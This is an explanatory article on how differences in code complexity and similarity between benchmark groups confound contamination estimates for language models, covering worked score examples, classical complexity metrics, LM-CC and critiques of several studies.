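# Code complexity and code similarity as confounds when comparing language model performance across benchmark groups

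## Why a score gap between two groups of code can have two causes

A code benchmark is a set of programming tasks for measuring how well a language model writes programs. Each task, or item, has a description of what the program should do and tests that check the model's answer. Many benchmarks also include a correct program for each item, called a reference solution. Developers train language models on huge collections of public text and code, and most benchmarks are also public, so a benchmark's items, or close copies of them, can end up in the training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model can score well by recalling answers, so its score overstates how well it can do new tasks.

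Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether it contains particular benchmark items. Instead, they compare a model's scores on two groups of items. The exposed group holds items that the model may have seen in training, and the clean group holds items that it presumably has not seen. The score gap is the score on the exposed group minus the score on the clean group, and many studies read a positive gap as a sign of contamination. But the gap also depends on how hard the two groups are. If the exposed items happen to be simpler, a model that remembers nothing will still do better on them. A difference between the groups that affects the score but is unrelated to exposure is a confound. For code, the most obvious possible confounds are how complex the programs are and what they are about.

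### Items, scores and dates

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python tasks that researchers still use. Each task has a function's name and inputs, a short English description, a reference solution and, on average, 7.7 tests. Chen and colleagues scored the model's code by running the tests rather than comparing it with the reference solution, because very different programs can do the same job.

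Their measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k generated answers is correct. To estimate it for one item, they generate n answers (200 in their case), count the number c that pass all tests, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn at random from the n all fail. With 10 answers of which 3 pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The benchmark's score is the average over items. Some evaluations, such as *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), generate a single deterministic answer per item, and pass@1 is then just the share of items solved.

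That average can hide large differences in difficulty between items. Chen and colleagues show three HumanEval items that their model Codex passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The easiest asks for a function that adds 1 to every number in a list, and the hardest asks the model to undo a simple scrambling of a string. A benchmark full of list increments would have given Codex a very high score, so a score depends on the mix of items as well as on the model.

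Researchers mostly sort items into groups by the model's cut-off date, which Cao, Zhang and Cheung (2024) define in *Concerned with Data Contamination?* as the date when training data collection ended. Published cut-off dates are approximate, often accurate only to the month, and some developers give none. Cao and colleagues compared models on Python functions from 2018 to 2023 and list three usual sources of a clean group.

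The most common choice is newer code. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collected 511 problems from programming contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, recorded each contest's date, and proposed scoring a model only on problems that appeared after its training cut-off date. If the developer gives no cut-off date, it uses the model's release date.

Another option is to write new items. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because GitHub, the source of their training data, already held more than ten repositories with solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces. But new problems soon spread into public code too. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched public GitHub repositories for HumanEval's task descriptions and found each one at least 43 times. They responded with 161 new problems called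 LBPP, for Less Basic Python Problems.

Researchers can also rewrite exposed code. They rename variables, flip an if-condition or turn a while loop into a for loop. The program still does the same job, but in a form the model was probably not trained on.

### Splitting the score gap

Write S(E) for the model's score on the exposed group and S(C) for its score on the clean group. Write S₀ for the score that the same model would get if its training data had never contained the items. On a group that really is clean, S(C) equals S₀(C), and the score gap splits into two parts:

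S(E) − S(C) = [S(E) − S₀(E)] + [S₀(E) − S₀(C)]

The left bracket is the exposure effect, the points that the model gained on the exposed group because it had seen the items. The right bracket is the difficulty difference, the gap that an unexposed model would show anyway. Reading the whole gap as contamination assumes that the difficulty difference is zero, which is called the matched-difficulty assumption. Cao and colleagues state explicitly that their comparison requires the two groups to be "on similar difficulty level", because otherwise a change in score is hard to explain.

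Nobody can observe S₀(E) because the model has already been trained, and collecting more items does not help. Zhang and Stadie (2026) proved this in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* for models that answer forecasting questions about past events. They assume that exposure does not lower the score on average and that a model cannot have memorised outcomes from after its cut-off date. Under those assumptions alone, scores and dates are compatible with any exposure effect from zero up to the largest that the scale allows. Applied to pass rates, this means that exposure may account for anywhere from 0 to 70 points of a 70% score on the exposed group. Researchers need information from another source to narrow that range.

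In the same paper, Zhang and Stadie found a gap without contamination. They tested five leading models only on questions whose outcomes became known after the models' cut-off dates, and four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions. They attribute this to models legitimately having more information about events close to their cut-off dates than about later ones. The same could happen with code if newer programs use library functions that did not exist when training ended. A model that had seen none of the test programs would also do worse on the newer ones, so this effect is a difference in difficulty.

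LBPP was designed to be harder than HumanEval. Matton and colleagues asked annotators for problems that a strong in-house model could not solve. GPT-4o solved 90% of HumanEval and 63% of LBPP, and Mistral Large solved 92% and 50%. Some of these 27- and 42-point gaps may well come from exposure to HumanEval, but we can't tell how much from the scores alone.

### A false alarm and a missed case

Suppose a model solves 80% of simple items and 40% of complex ones, and saw none of them in training. A researcher compares an old group, in which 75% of the items are simple, with a new group, in which 25% are. The model scores 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 40 = 70% on the old group and 0.25 × 80 + 0.75 × 40 = 50% on the new one. The 20-point gap is in the direction that contamination would produce, but it comes entirely from the difference in complexity.

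Now suppose the model has seen the old group, and this adds 10 points to its score there. Half of the old items are simple, so the model would have scored 60% without exposure and scores 70% with it. The new group is 75% simple, and the model scores 70% there too. The gap is zero, and a researcher who trusts it will wrongly conclude that the benchmark is not contaminated.

| Case | Group | Simple items | Score without exposure | Added by exposure | Observed score |
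|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Old | 75% | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| False alarm | New | 25% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Missed case | Old | 50% | 60% | 10 | 70% |
| Missed case | New | 75% | 70% | 0 | 70% |

In both cases the difficulty difference equals the model's 40-point advantage on simple items times the difference in the share of simple items, so an imbalance of 10 percentage points produces a gap of 4 points in the score. This advantage varies between models. A stronger model that solves 95% of simple items and 85% of complex ones would show a gap of only 5 points on the groups in the false-alarm example. A researcher who saw gaps of 20 points for one model and 5 for the other might conclude that only the weaker model was contaminated, even though neither was.

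A missing score gap calls for the same caution as a visible one. *Test of Time* (2025) took 400 LiveCodeBench problems, on which GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse when the problems dated from after their cut-offs, and had another model reword the problem statements so that the same solutions still applied. The clear drop then disappeared. The rewording may have blocked recall or changed how hard the problems were. Either way, the underlying problems and their dates were the same, so similar scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a model never saw the older problems.

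### How similarity misleads

Besides complexity, researchers measure how similar the two groups are to each other, or how similar a group is to the training data. Similarity can distort the comparison in several separate ways.

If an item in the clean group closely resembles something in the training data, S(C) is higher than S₀(C), and the gap shrinks. In the extreme case, exposure adds 10 points to both groups and nothing to the gap. Selecting the clean group by date does not prevent this, because programmers copy old code into new files. Filtering the training data for text matches does not reliably prevent it either. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched The Stack, a public code collection whose makers had already removed text matches with HumanEval. They still found what their method counts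 as a perfect match for 18.9% of HumanEval's reference solutions. Synthetic training data, which developers generate with other models, can also contain near-copies. Matton and colleagues found many tasks equivalent to HumanEval's in a popular synthetic dataset. Training one of their own models on that dataset raised its HumanEval score by 9% but did not change its LBPP score.

Dissimilar groups cause a separate problem, because groups with different mixes of tasks usually differ in difficulty. Matton and colleagues found that, of the LBPP problems that two quite different models both failed, 21% involved two- or three-dimensional arrays and 18% involved graph algorithms. A clean group with more graph problems would probably be harder even if its programs were not longer or more branched.

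LiveCodeBench shows how hard it is to rule out a second cause. A DeepSeek model scored about 60% on LeetCode problems from May 2023 but about 0% on those from September, while scores on problems from AtCoder, another contest site, stayed fairly stable. The DeepSeek developers may have trained on LeetCode solutions, or LeetCode's contests may have changed. The difficulty labels suggest contamination. By Jain and colleagues' counts, 22% of all problems before September 2023 are labelled "hard", against 25% from September on, a shift far too small to explain the collapse. But the labels are coarse, and Zhang and Stadie describe the later contests in LiveCodeBench as harder. *CurveShift* (2026), which also restricted the benchmark to problems newer than each model, does not describe its result as corrected for contamination, because the mix of problems drifts over time.

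Similarity to the training data can also be a sign that an item is easy. Any large collection of code contains programs similar to short, ordinary ones, whether or not anyone copied them. One item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for the closest whole number smaller than n, and its reference solution returns n − 1. Riddell and colleagues found ten or more similar programs in the training data, but the model still failed the item. Another MBPP item asks for the number of positive values in a list. They found an unrelated function that counts the values that are zero or less, and the matching tool, which compares syntax trees, scored the pair 100 out of 100. They call this score "semantic", although the two functions do nearly opposite things, and they count any item with a score of 100 as seen.

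In Riddell and colleagues' best-known result, StarCoderBase, a model trained on The Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP items with the closest matches in its training data and 22% of the tenth with the most distant matches. If common programs are also easy programs, difficulty explains some of that 50-point gap. Riddell and colleagues found no visible relation between the length of a reference solution and its similarity score, and on MBPP a check with models trained on other data also gave evidence against easiness as the explanation. However, length is a crude measure of difficulty, and any study that sorts items by their similarity to training data needs to check whether the groups also differ in difficulty.

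### One comparison by date

*ComplexCodeEval* (Feng, Chong and colleagues, 2024) made a typical comparison of this kind. It introduced a benchmark of Java and Python functions from popular GitHub repositories and tested nine open models, all now old, on two samples. The "leaked" sample came from files created before 1 January 2023, and the "non-leaked" sample from files created on or after 15 September 2023. The models either generated a function from its description or completed a half-written one. The scores below are averages over the nine models and measure similarity to the reference solution from 0 to 100, using CodeBLEU for generation and BLEU for completion.

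| Task | Leaked | Non-leaked | Score gap | Exact matches, leaked | Exact matches, non-leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Python | 33.69 | 30.59 | 3.10 | 8 | 0 |
| Generation, Java | 42.37 | 41.16 | 1.22 | 3 | 0 |
| Completion, Python | 30.14 | 22.83 | 7.31 | 7 | 0 |
| Completion, Java | 45.75 | 40.74 | 5.02 | 15 | 1 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that models do better on leaked data and that such data inflates scores. Their best evidence is the exact matches. They argue that a model could hardly reproduce a function word for word from its description unless it had seen the code, since the function depends on names defined elsewhere. This is reasonable, but there are very few exact matches. The paper's percentages come in steps of 1.19, or one item in 84, so the Python generation figure amounts to 8 exact matches among 756 answers. If those 8 answers had earned the non-leaked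 average instead of full marks, the leaked score would drop by about 0.7 points. The other 2.4 or so points of the 3.1-point gap could reflect partial recall, difficulty or chance.

The results for individual models do not show which cause produced the gap. In Java generation, four of the nine models scored higher on the non-leaked sample. In Python, eight of the nine scored higher on the leaked sample, but this is weaker evidence of leakage than it seems because all nine answered the same items. If the older functions in the leaked sample happened to be easier, that would have raised every model's score.

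To rule out a difference in difficulty, Feng and colleagues would first need to show that the two samples are alike, but the average complexity they report describes the whole benchmark, not each sample. The models also received the rest of the file along with the task. On the non-leaked Python sample, that context alone raised the average score from 25.10 to 30.59, an increase larger than the entire gap between the samples. Older files plausibly contain more code after an extra year or more of additions, which would make their functions easier to write even for a model that had never seen them. The gap in CodeBLEU also may not mean a gap in pass@k, because CodeBLEU rewards resemblance to the reference solution, and Chen and colleagues found that its simpler relative BLEU often fails to separate correct programs from incorrect ones.

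The most direct evidence would be the score gap for a model that had seen neither sample. Feng and colleagues nearly had such a model in GPT-3.5-Turbo, which they used elsewhere in the study but left out of the comparison by date. They list its cut-off date as October 2021, so files created between then and the end of 2022 should have been as new to it as the later ones. Often no such model is available. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that most of the benchmarks it examined had no model with a cut-off date early enough to serve as a clean reference.

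## Measuring complexity, and whether it predicts model failure

To show that an exposed group and a clean group are equally hard, researchers need a measure of difficulty that does not come from the model under test. Many use code complexity metrics, which software engineers have used since the 1970s to estimate how hard a program is to test and maintain. These metrics are quick to compute and require only the source code. But their inventors designed them for human programmers, and the evidence that they predict where language models fail is mixed.

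### Counting paths, nesting and symbols

Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976. It is the number of linearly independent paths through a program, roughly the smallest set of routes from start to finish that can be combined to describe every other route. To compute it, one draws the program as a control-flow graph, in which each node is a step and each edge leads to a step that can come next. For a graph with E edges, N nodes and P separate pieces,

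cyclomatic complexity = E − N + 2P

A single function is one piece, so P is 1. This function counts the positive numbers in a list:

```python
def count_positive(numbers):
    count = 0
    for x in numbers:
        if x > 0:
            count += 1
    return count
```

Its graph has five nodes: the assignment at the top, the loop's check for another number, the if-test, the line that adds 1, and the return. The assignment leads to the loop check, which leads either to the if-test or to the return. The if-test leads either to the addition or back to the loop check, and the addition also leads back to the loop check. That makes six edges, so the complexity is 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Counting the decision points (one `for` and one `if`) and adding one gives the same answer faster.

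Only decisions count. A hundred lines of dense arithmetic without a branch have a cyclomatic complexity of 1, and so does the MBPP solution that just returns n − 1. The arrangement of the decisions makes no difference either. The next two functions contain the same statements in the same order and differ only in their names and indentation:

```python
def count_true(a, b, c):
    n = 0
    if a:
        n = n + 1
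    if b:
        n = n + 1
    if c:
        n = n + 1
    return n

def count_leading_true(a, b, c):
    n = 0
    if a:
        n = n + 1
        if b:
            n = n + 1
            if c:
                n = n + 1
    return n
```

The flat function counts how many of three values are true, and the nested one counts how many are true before the first false one. Both have three decision points and a cyclomatic complexity of 4.

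Cognitive complexity gives the two functions different scores. The software company Sonar developed the measure in 2016, and G. Ann Campbell set out its rules in a 2018 white paper. IBM explains that the score rises wherever code breaks the normal linear flow, for instance with a loop, a conditional or recursion, and that nesting adds a penalty because developers find nested code harder to understand. An `if` or a loop adds one point, plus one for each level of nesting around it. The flat function therefore scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and the nested one 1 + 2 + 3 = 6.

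Maurice Halstead's metrics, from 1977, ignore control flow and count symbols. Operators are symbols such as + and >, and operands are the variables and constants they act on. With n₁ distinct operators, n₂ distinct operands and N₂ operands in total,

difficulty = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂)

so a program scores higher if it uses many kinds of operators or keeps reusing the same operands. Halstead's volume is the total number of symbols times the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct ones, and his effort is difficulty times volume. The flat and nested functions get identical Halstead scores because they use the same symbols.

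The maintainability index combines several of these measures. In its usual form it is

171 − 5.2 ln(volume) − 0.23 × cyclomatic complexity − 16.2 ln(lines of code)

and higher values mean code that is easier to maintain. Doubling the number of lines costs 11.2 points, as much as 49 extra decision points. Two groups with the same average index are therefore likely to be similar in length, but they may differ a good deal in branching.

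### Which code to measure, and with what tool

The reference solution is the obvious thing to measure in a code generation benchmark because it exists before any model answers, but it is only one of many possible solutions. For example, the body of `count_positive` could be a single line, `return sum(1 for x in numbers if x > 0)`. If the exposed group's solutions were written by people who write out their loops and the clean group's by people who prefer compact code, the groups will differ in length, and perhaps in measured complexity, even if the tasks are equally hard.

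Whether the compact version also has a lower cyclomatic complexity depends on the tool. Radon, a popular Python tool, counts the expression in brackets as a loop and its condition as a branch, so the result is still 3. In *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension*, Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026) wrote their own count and list `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `except` and Boolean operators as examples of decision points. A script that looked only for those statements would return 1 for the compact version. Halstead scores vary even more. If assignments and keywords such as `for` and `return` count as operators, the body of `count_positive` has a difficulty of 5.4. Radon counts only arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, which gives a difficulty of 1. Researchers should use the same tool for both groups and name it.

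Some researchers measure the complexity of the code that the model wrote. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HumanEval in which the task is to return the even digits between two numbers. GPT-4o's wrong answer has a Halstead effort of 94.89, against 42.79 for the reference solution. Both programs attempt the same task, so the difference comes from the model's attempt rather than the benchmark item. This measure is also poorly suited to contamination research, because a model that remembers a reference solution will write code exactly as complex as that solution. Exposure would therefore change the quantity that is supposed to show that the groups match.

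Other tasks give the model code to start from. When the model has to predict a program's output, fix a bug or translate a program into another language, the natural program to measure is the one it reads. Completion falls between these tasks and writing code from scratch. In the completion task of Feng and colleagues, the models received a half-written function, so the complexity of the whole function includes decisions they did not have to make. The complexity of the missing half is a better guide to how hard the function is to complete, though the visible half may still matter because the model has to read it. No code metric covers the task description, which can be vague or assume specialist knowledge even if the solution is short.

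### Scores usually fall as complexity rises

In the newest test, from September 2026, Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues asked two older models, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and CodeLlama-7B, to predict what each of 300 Python functions from five benchmarks returns for a given input, without writing out any reasoning. They sorted the functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 got 93.5% right in the Low band (complexity 1 to 3), 80.0% in the Medium band (4 to 6) and 52.8% in the High band (7 or more). CodeLlama-7B's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 69.2% to 47.2% across the same bands.

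These rates show why comparing average complexity isn't enough. Suppose every function in one group has a complexity of 4, while in another group half have 1 and half have 7. Both groups average 4. At DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rates, and with nesting depths to match, the model would score 80.0% on the uniform group and about 73.2% on the mixed one. A researcher who compared the whole distributions would see that the groups differ.

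The bands differ in more than complexity, however. All 72 High functions come from LeetCode or BigCodeBench-Hard, a benchmark of practical tasks with many library calls. All 108 Low functions come from HumanEval, MBPP or CRUXEval, a benchmark of short functions made for output prediction. Only the Medium band draws on all five. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues report correct answers both by band and by benchmark, and subtracting one set of counts from the other splits the Medium band by source:

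| Model | Source | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | HumanEval, MBPP, CRUXEval | 93.5% (101 of 108) | 80.6% (79 of 98) | none |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | LeetCode, BigCodeBench-Hard | none | 77.3% (17 of 22) | 52.8% (38 of 72) |
| CodeLlama-7B | HumanEval, MBPP, CRUXEval | 87.0% (94 of 108) | 73.5% (72 of 98) | none |
| CodeLlama-7B | LeetCode, BigCodeBench-Hard | none | 50.0% (11 of 22) | 47.2% (34 of 72) |

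DeepSeek-Coder-V2's accuracy still drops by about 25 points from Medium to High complexity within the same two benchmarks. CodeLlama-7B's accuracy drops by less than 3 points in that comparison, but it falls by more than 23 points when the benchmark changes within the Medium band. Most of its apparent decline from Medium to High therefore comes from the source of the functions. These figures are rough because one of the cells has only 22 functions, but they show how easily a difference between benchmarks can be mistaken for an effect of complexity. Exposure during training may explain part of that difference, since HumanEval and MBPP have been public for years and supply most of the simple functions.

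Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CodeMind*, also found negative correlations between complexity metrics and model performance across several code reasoning tasks, most of them moderate to strong and a few slight. Dependencies within a class mattered most when a model only had to follow one run of a program, while cyclomatic complexity mattered most when it had to understand what the whole program does, plausibly because it then has to consider every path. Liu and Jabbarvand (2025), in *A Tool for In-depth Analysis of Code Execution Reasoning*, found a moderate to strong negative correlation between cyclomatic complexity and correct output prediction for every model they studied on four benchmarks. They note that the benchmark programs are not very complex by real-world standards and that other factors seem to matter too. *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026) extends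 the finding to translating Python programs into TLA+, a language for specifying how systems behave. Models produced fewer runnable translations for programs with higher cyclomatic complexity, deeper loops or more variables.

Those tasks all involve reading code. The most direct test of writing code is *DynaCode* (2025), a benchmark by Hu, Duan and colleagues. They sorted 405 short problems into four units by the cyclomatic complexity of their reference solutions, measured with Radon, and then chained problems within each unit so that one function calls another. Average pass@1 across 12 models was 40.9% in Unit 1, 29.0% in Unit 2, 36.0% in Unit 3 and 24.7% in Unit 4, which is less regular than the progressive decline they describe. Seven of the 12 models did better in Unit 3 than in the less complex Unit 2. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, solved 27.5% of Unit 2 and 54.9% of Unit 3.

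*DynaCode* also mixes complexity with exposure. Most of its problems come from an extended version of MBPP, which the models may well have seen. To reduce contamination, Hu and colleagues added 40 recent LeetCode problems, all in the two more complex units (22 in Unit 3 and 18 in Unit 4). Lower scores in those units could therefore partly reflect the newer problems, and the unit scores don't show by how much. Comparing GPT-4o's 72.2% on the extended MBPP with its 55.4% on *DynaCode* doesn't settle this either, because chaining functions together makes the tasks harder even for a model that has memorised nothing.

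Sepidband and colleagues computed 53 complexity metrics for code that models had written and trained a logistic regression on them to predict whether the code passes its tests. They report accuracies of up to 92.1% and conclude that complexity correlates with success. But when a model passes most tasks, always guessing "pass" is also accurate. For each model, the table compares that guess with their best result from five ways of selecting metrics. Where they ran a model twice and got different pass rates, the table gives both.

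| Benchmark | Model | Always guessing "pass" | Best prediction from complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | GPT-4o | 89% | 92.1% |
| HumanEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 68.3% |
| HumanEval | Llama 3.1 8B | 68% | 71.4% |
| MBPP | GPT-4o | 68–70% | 74.0% |
| MBPP | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67% | 64.5% |
| MBPP | Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 66.2% |
| LeetCode | GPT-4o | 91–92% | 89.7% |
| LeetCode | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 81.4% |
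| LeetCode | Llama 3.1 8B | 66% | 69.3% |

The headline 92.1% amounts to about five more correct predictions than the simple rule makes on HumanEval's 164 tasks. Using complexity raises accuracy by more than 10 points in two of the nine cases and by a few points in four, and it makes no difference or lowers accuracy in the other three. Failed code tended to be more complex than successful code for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but simpler for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo often left out something the task required.

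None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. A model that gets nearly everything right has few failures for complexity to predict, so the effect may be much smaller for such models on the same items and reappear only on harder ones. Before using complexity to match groups, researchers should check, on clean items, that it predicts the scores of the models they are comparing.

### How much of the effect is length

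Longer programs usually contain more decision points, and they leave more room for mistakes whether or not they branch. If length causes the failures, cyclomatic complexity will correlate with failure only because it rises with length, and a researcher could match groups on line counts without computing complexity from the control-flow graph.

Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found some support for this view. They asked models whether a proposed output was right for a given program and input. The strongest model, GPT-OSS 120B, was correct 96% of the time. They also tried to predict each model's successes from about 300 features of the program and the test case, including cyclomatic complexity, loop counts and properties of the syntax tree. They scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher predicted value than a randomly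 chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average AUROC was 0.55 with all features and rose to 0.63 when they cut the set to about 17 features per model. The features they selected most often were related to code length.

A second predictor, a small language model trained on the raw program, input and proposed output, reached 0.86, so the standard metrics evidently leave out much of what makes a case hard. Some of what they leave out is unrelated to the program, because this predictor can also learn which kinds of proposed outputs a model tends to misjudge.

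Some evidence points the other way. *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026), which examines how the complexity of training code affects a model's reasoning, found that cyclomatic complexity gave a steadier signal than the number of logical lines of code. That result concerns what to train on, however, rather than which items are hard. A regression by Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues is more relevant. It included four metrics, one of which was Halstead volume, largely a measure of size. With the other metrics held fixed, each additional point of cyclomatic complexity multiplied DeepSeek-Coder-V2's odds of a correct answer by 0.66. But another of the metrics was a count of branching statements, which is nearly the same as cyclomatic complexity, so the 0.66 is hard to interpret on its own. The regression also doesn't account for which benchmark a function came from.

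Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, tested the question directly. In the version of February 2026 they ran DeepSeek-V3 on 271 program repair items, 535 code translation items and 162 execution reasoning items, in which a model works out what a program does when it runs. For each metric they ranked the items, cut the ranking into about ten equal groups, and took each group's median complexity and mean score. They then computed a Spearman correlation, which measures how well one ranking agrees with another, from −1 to 1. To control for length they used the partial correlation. If r with two subscripts is the correlation between complexity (c), score (s) and length (l), it is

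r(cs, given l) = (r_cs − r_cl × r_sl) / √((1 − r_cl²)(1 − r_sl²))

The partial correlation between complexity and score, controlling for length, is the correlation left after removing what length explains in both. Xie and colleagues conclude that with length controlled, classical metrics "exhibit no consistent correlation with LLM performance". In an appendix, they make the stronger claim that controlling for length eliminates the signal, because cyclomatic complexity is roughly a linear function of length.

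After controlling for length, the reported correlation for cyclomatic complexity is still −0.73 and −0.67 in two of the three tasks. "No consistent correlation" is fair if it means that the result varies with the task and the metric, but not if it means that cyclomatic complexity stops mattering once length is fixed.

The coefficients deserve less trust than their size suggests, because grouping inflates correlations. Averaging 27 or 54 items removes most of the random variation between individual items and leaves the trend. In the data of Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, cyclomatic complexity and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's correctness correlate at −0.41 across the 300 functions, but at −1 across the three bands, since accuracy falls at each step. The −0.41 is the better guide to how well complexity predicts failure on a single item.

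Grouping also leaves very few data points for a significance test. With ten points and one variable controlled, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected. For a coefficient of −0.67, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.92 to −0.01. The estimate also becomes unstable when complexity and length are strongly correlated. Suppose they correlate at 0.95 across the groups, and length and score correlate at −0.90. Controlling for length, the partial correlation between complexity and score is −0.70 if their raw correlation is −0.95, but only −0.33 if it is −0.90. A few groups changing rank could cause such a shift.

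Xie and colleagues also repeated each analysis with 9, 10 and 11 groups and reported the significant result with the largest absolute value. Picking the largest of three results inflates the estimates, although they present it as a way to make them more stable. They also reported only estimates that passed a significance threshold of 0.6 or 0.7, so no reported estimate could be small. They needed a regression on all 968 items, with length and complexity as predictors and a separate baseline for each task.

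The abstract of *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, as revised in May 2026 for the machine learning conference ICML, states that classical metrics show no consistent correlation with performance. It no longer includes the condition that length is controlled for, though the summary for lay readers still does. The broader claim is harder to reconcile with the negative correlations that *CodeMind* and others found without controlling for length.

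### A metric built from a model's uncertainty

Xie and colleagues propose a replacement, LM-CC. It starts from the idea that a model finds code hard where it cannot predict what comes next, and that deep nesting and branching compound the problem. They compute it as follows:

1. Remove the comments and split the program into tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes.
2. Run a language model, CodeLlama-7B, over the program. At each position, calculate the entropy of its prediction, −Σ p log p over all possible next tokens. Entropy is low if the model is nearly sure of the next token and high if it considers many tokens plausible.
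3. Start a new unit wherever the entropy is in roughly the top third of values, and at syntactic boundaries such as the start of a loop or function.
4. Arrange the units in a tree, using the boundaries and the indentation, so that the body of a loop sits below the loop.
5. Give each unit a level d, its depth in the tree, and a branching factor b, the number of units directly below it. Then add up 0.8 × b + 0.2 × d over all units.

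With length controlled, LM-CC correlates with the scores at up to −0.93 for repair, −0.97 for translation and −0.92 for execution reasoning. These figures are inflated in the same way as the others because they come from the same grouping procedure. LM-CC also had an advantage because Xie and colleagues chose its weight of 0.8 after trying a range of values on the same three tasks, whereas the classical metrics have no weight to tune. A fair comparison would choose the weight on some tasks and test it on others.

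They also argue that LM-CC captures nesting where cyclomatic complexity cannot. For n if-else statements, cyclomatic complexity is n + 1 whether the statements are sequential or nested, while LM-CC grows in proportion to n for the flat program and to n² for the nested one. This holds for large n, but for small n the flat program scores higher. By their description of the two trees, the flat program has 3n + 1 units and an LM-CC of 4n + 0.2, and the nested one has 2n + 1 units and an LM-CC of 0.2n² + 2.2n + 0.2. With three statements, the flat program scores 12.2 and the nested one 8.6. The scores are equal at nine statements, and the nested program scores higher only from ten on. Few benchmark solutions nest ten conditionals. For ordinary code, LM-CC can therefore rank flat and nested programs in the opposite order to cognitive complexity, partly because the flat program has more branches.

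LM-CC is also risky to adjust for when comparing an exposed group with a clean one. A model can predict code well if it saw that code in training, so exposure itself may lower the score.

### Equal complexity, unequal difficulty

Xie and colleagues' most useful result for group comparisons comes from comparing pass rates on original and rewritten versions of the same programs. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to make the programs easier to read without changing the programs' behavior or cyclomatic complexity. They allowed up to ten attempts per program and kept only rewrites with a lower LM-CC and the same cyclomatic complexity. They excluded programs whose LM-CC was already low.

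| Task | Items | Pass rate, original | Pass rate, rewritten | Gain in items | Cyclomatic complexity, both | LM-CC, original | LM-CC, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair | 58 | 13.4% | 16.2% | 1.6 | 18.3 | 77.7 | 72.5 |
| Code translation | 99 | 42.2% | 46.5% | 4.3 | 11.0 | 45.9 | 40.9 |
| Execution reasoning | 60 | 97.8% | 98.3% | 0.3 | 4.1 | 12.9 | 9.4 |

Pass rates rose in all three tasks while average cyclomatic complexity stayed the same. If one benchmark group had contained the originals and another the rewrites, the groups would have had the same average cyclomatic complexity, but their translation scores would still have differed by more than 4 points. That difference is about as large as some gaps that researchers attribute to contamination.

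The gains are small in absolute terms, between a third of an item and about four items, though Xie and colleagues call them statistically significant. Most of the pass rates do not match a whole number of items, so they must be averages over several runs. More runs make the average for these programs more precise but give little evidence about whether other programs would show the same gain. The equivalence check for the repair result was also weak, because Xie and colleagues only required that a rewritten buggy program still fail its tests. A rewrite could pass this check with a different bug that is easier to fix.

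The experiment also does not show that lower LM-CC caused the gains. The instruction was to improve readability, so the rewrites probably also have clearer names and more conventional phrasing. They are also in the style of a language model, which may make them easier for other language models to process. Isolating the effect of LM-CC would have required control rewrites that improved readability in the same way but left LM-CC unchanged. For matching groups, it matters more that something other than cyclomatic complexity changed the scores than what that something was.

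Library calls are a likely source of larger differences. *CodeGlance* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested output prediction on 50 short data analysis programs, in one version with the well-known Python libraries pandas and NumPy and in another with every library call renamed to one from an invented library, so that a model has to guess what the function does from its name. Renaming calls does not affect control flow, so both versions average 5.7 lines and a cyclomatic complexity of 1.02, close to the metric's minimum. GPT-4o got 56.0% of the renamed programs right. It got 73.2% on a larger set of programs with familiar library calls, even though their average complexity is slightly higher, at 1.33. Qwen2.5-3B, a much smaller model, scored 6.0% and 37.5%.

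The larger set contains different programs, so unfamiliar names may not explain the whole difference. Still, complexity would have predicted the opposite order. Code that calls libraries released after a model's cut-off date can therefore be harder for the model than older code with the same length and the same path and symbol counts.

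## Measuring similarity between groups of code

Two groups of programs can match in length and complexity but differ in content, such as the libraries they call. Researchers measure how similar programs are to detect these differences and to find copies of benchmark items. They need a measure that scores each pair of programs and a statistic that summarizes those scores for whole groups. The statistic gets less attention than the measure, but a poorly chosen one can hide dozens of exact copies.

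### Comparing programs as text

Software engineers classify copied code, or clones, by how much it has changed. *The Fault in our Stars* (Siddiq, Dristi and colleagues, 2024) uses three types. A type 1 clone differs from the original only in layout and comments. A type 2 clone can also have different names, constants and data types. A type 3 clone also has added, deleted or changed statements. Programs that do the same job but share no copied code fall outside all three types.

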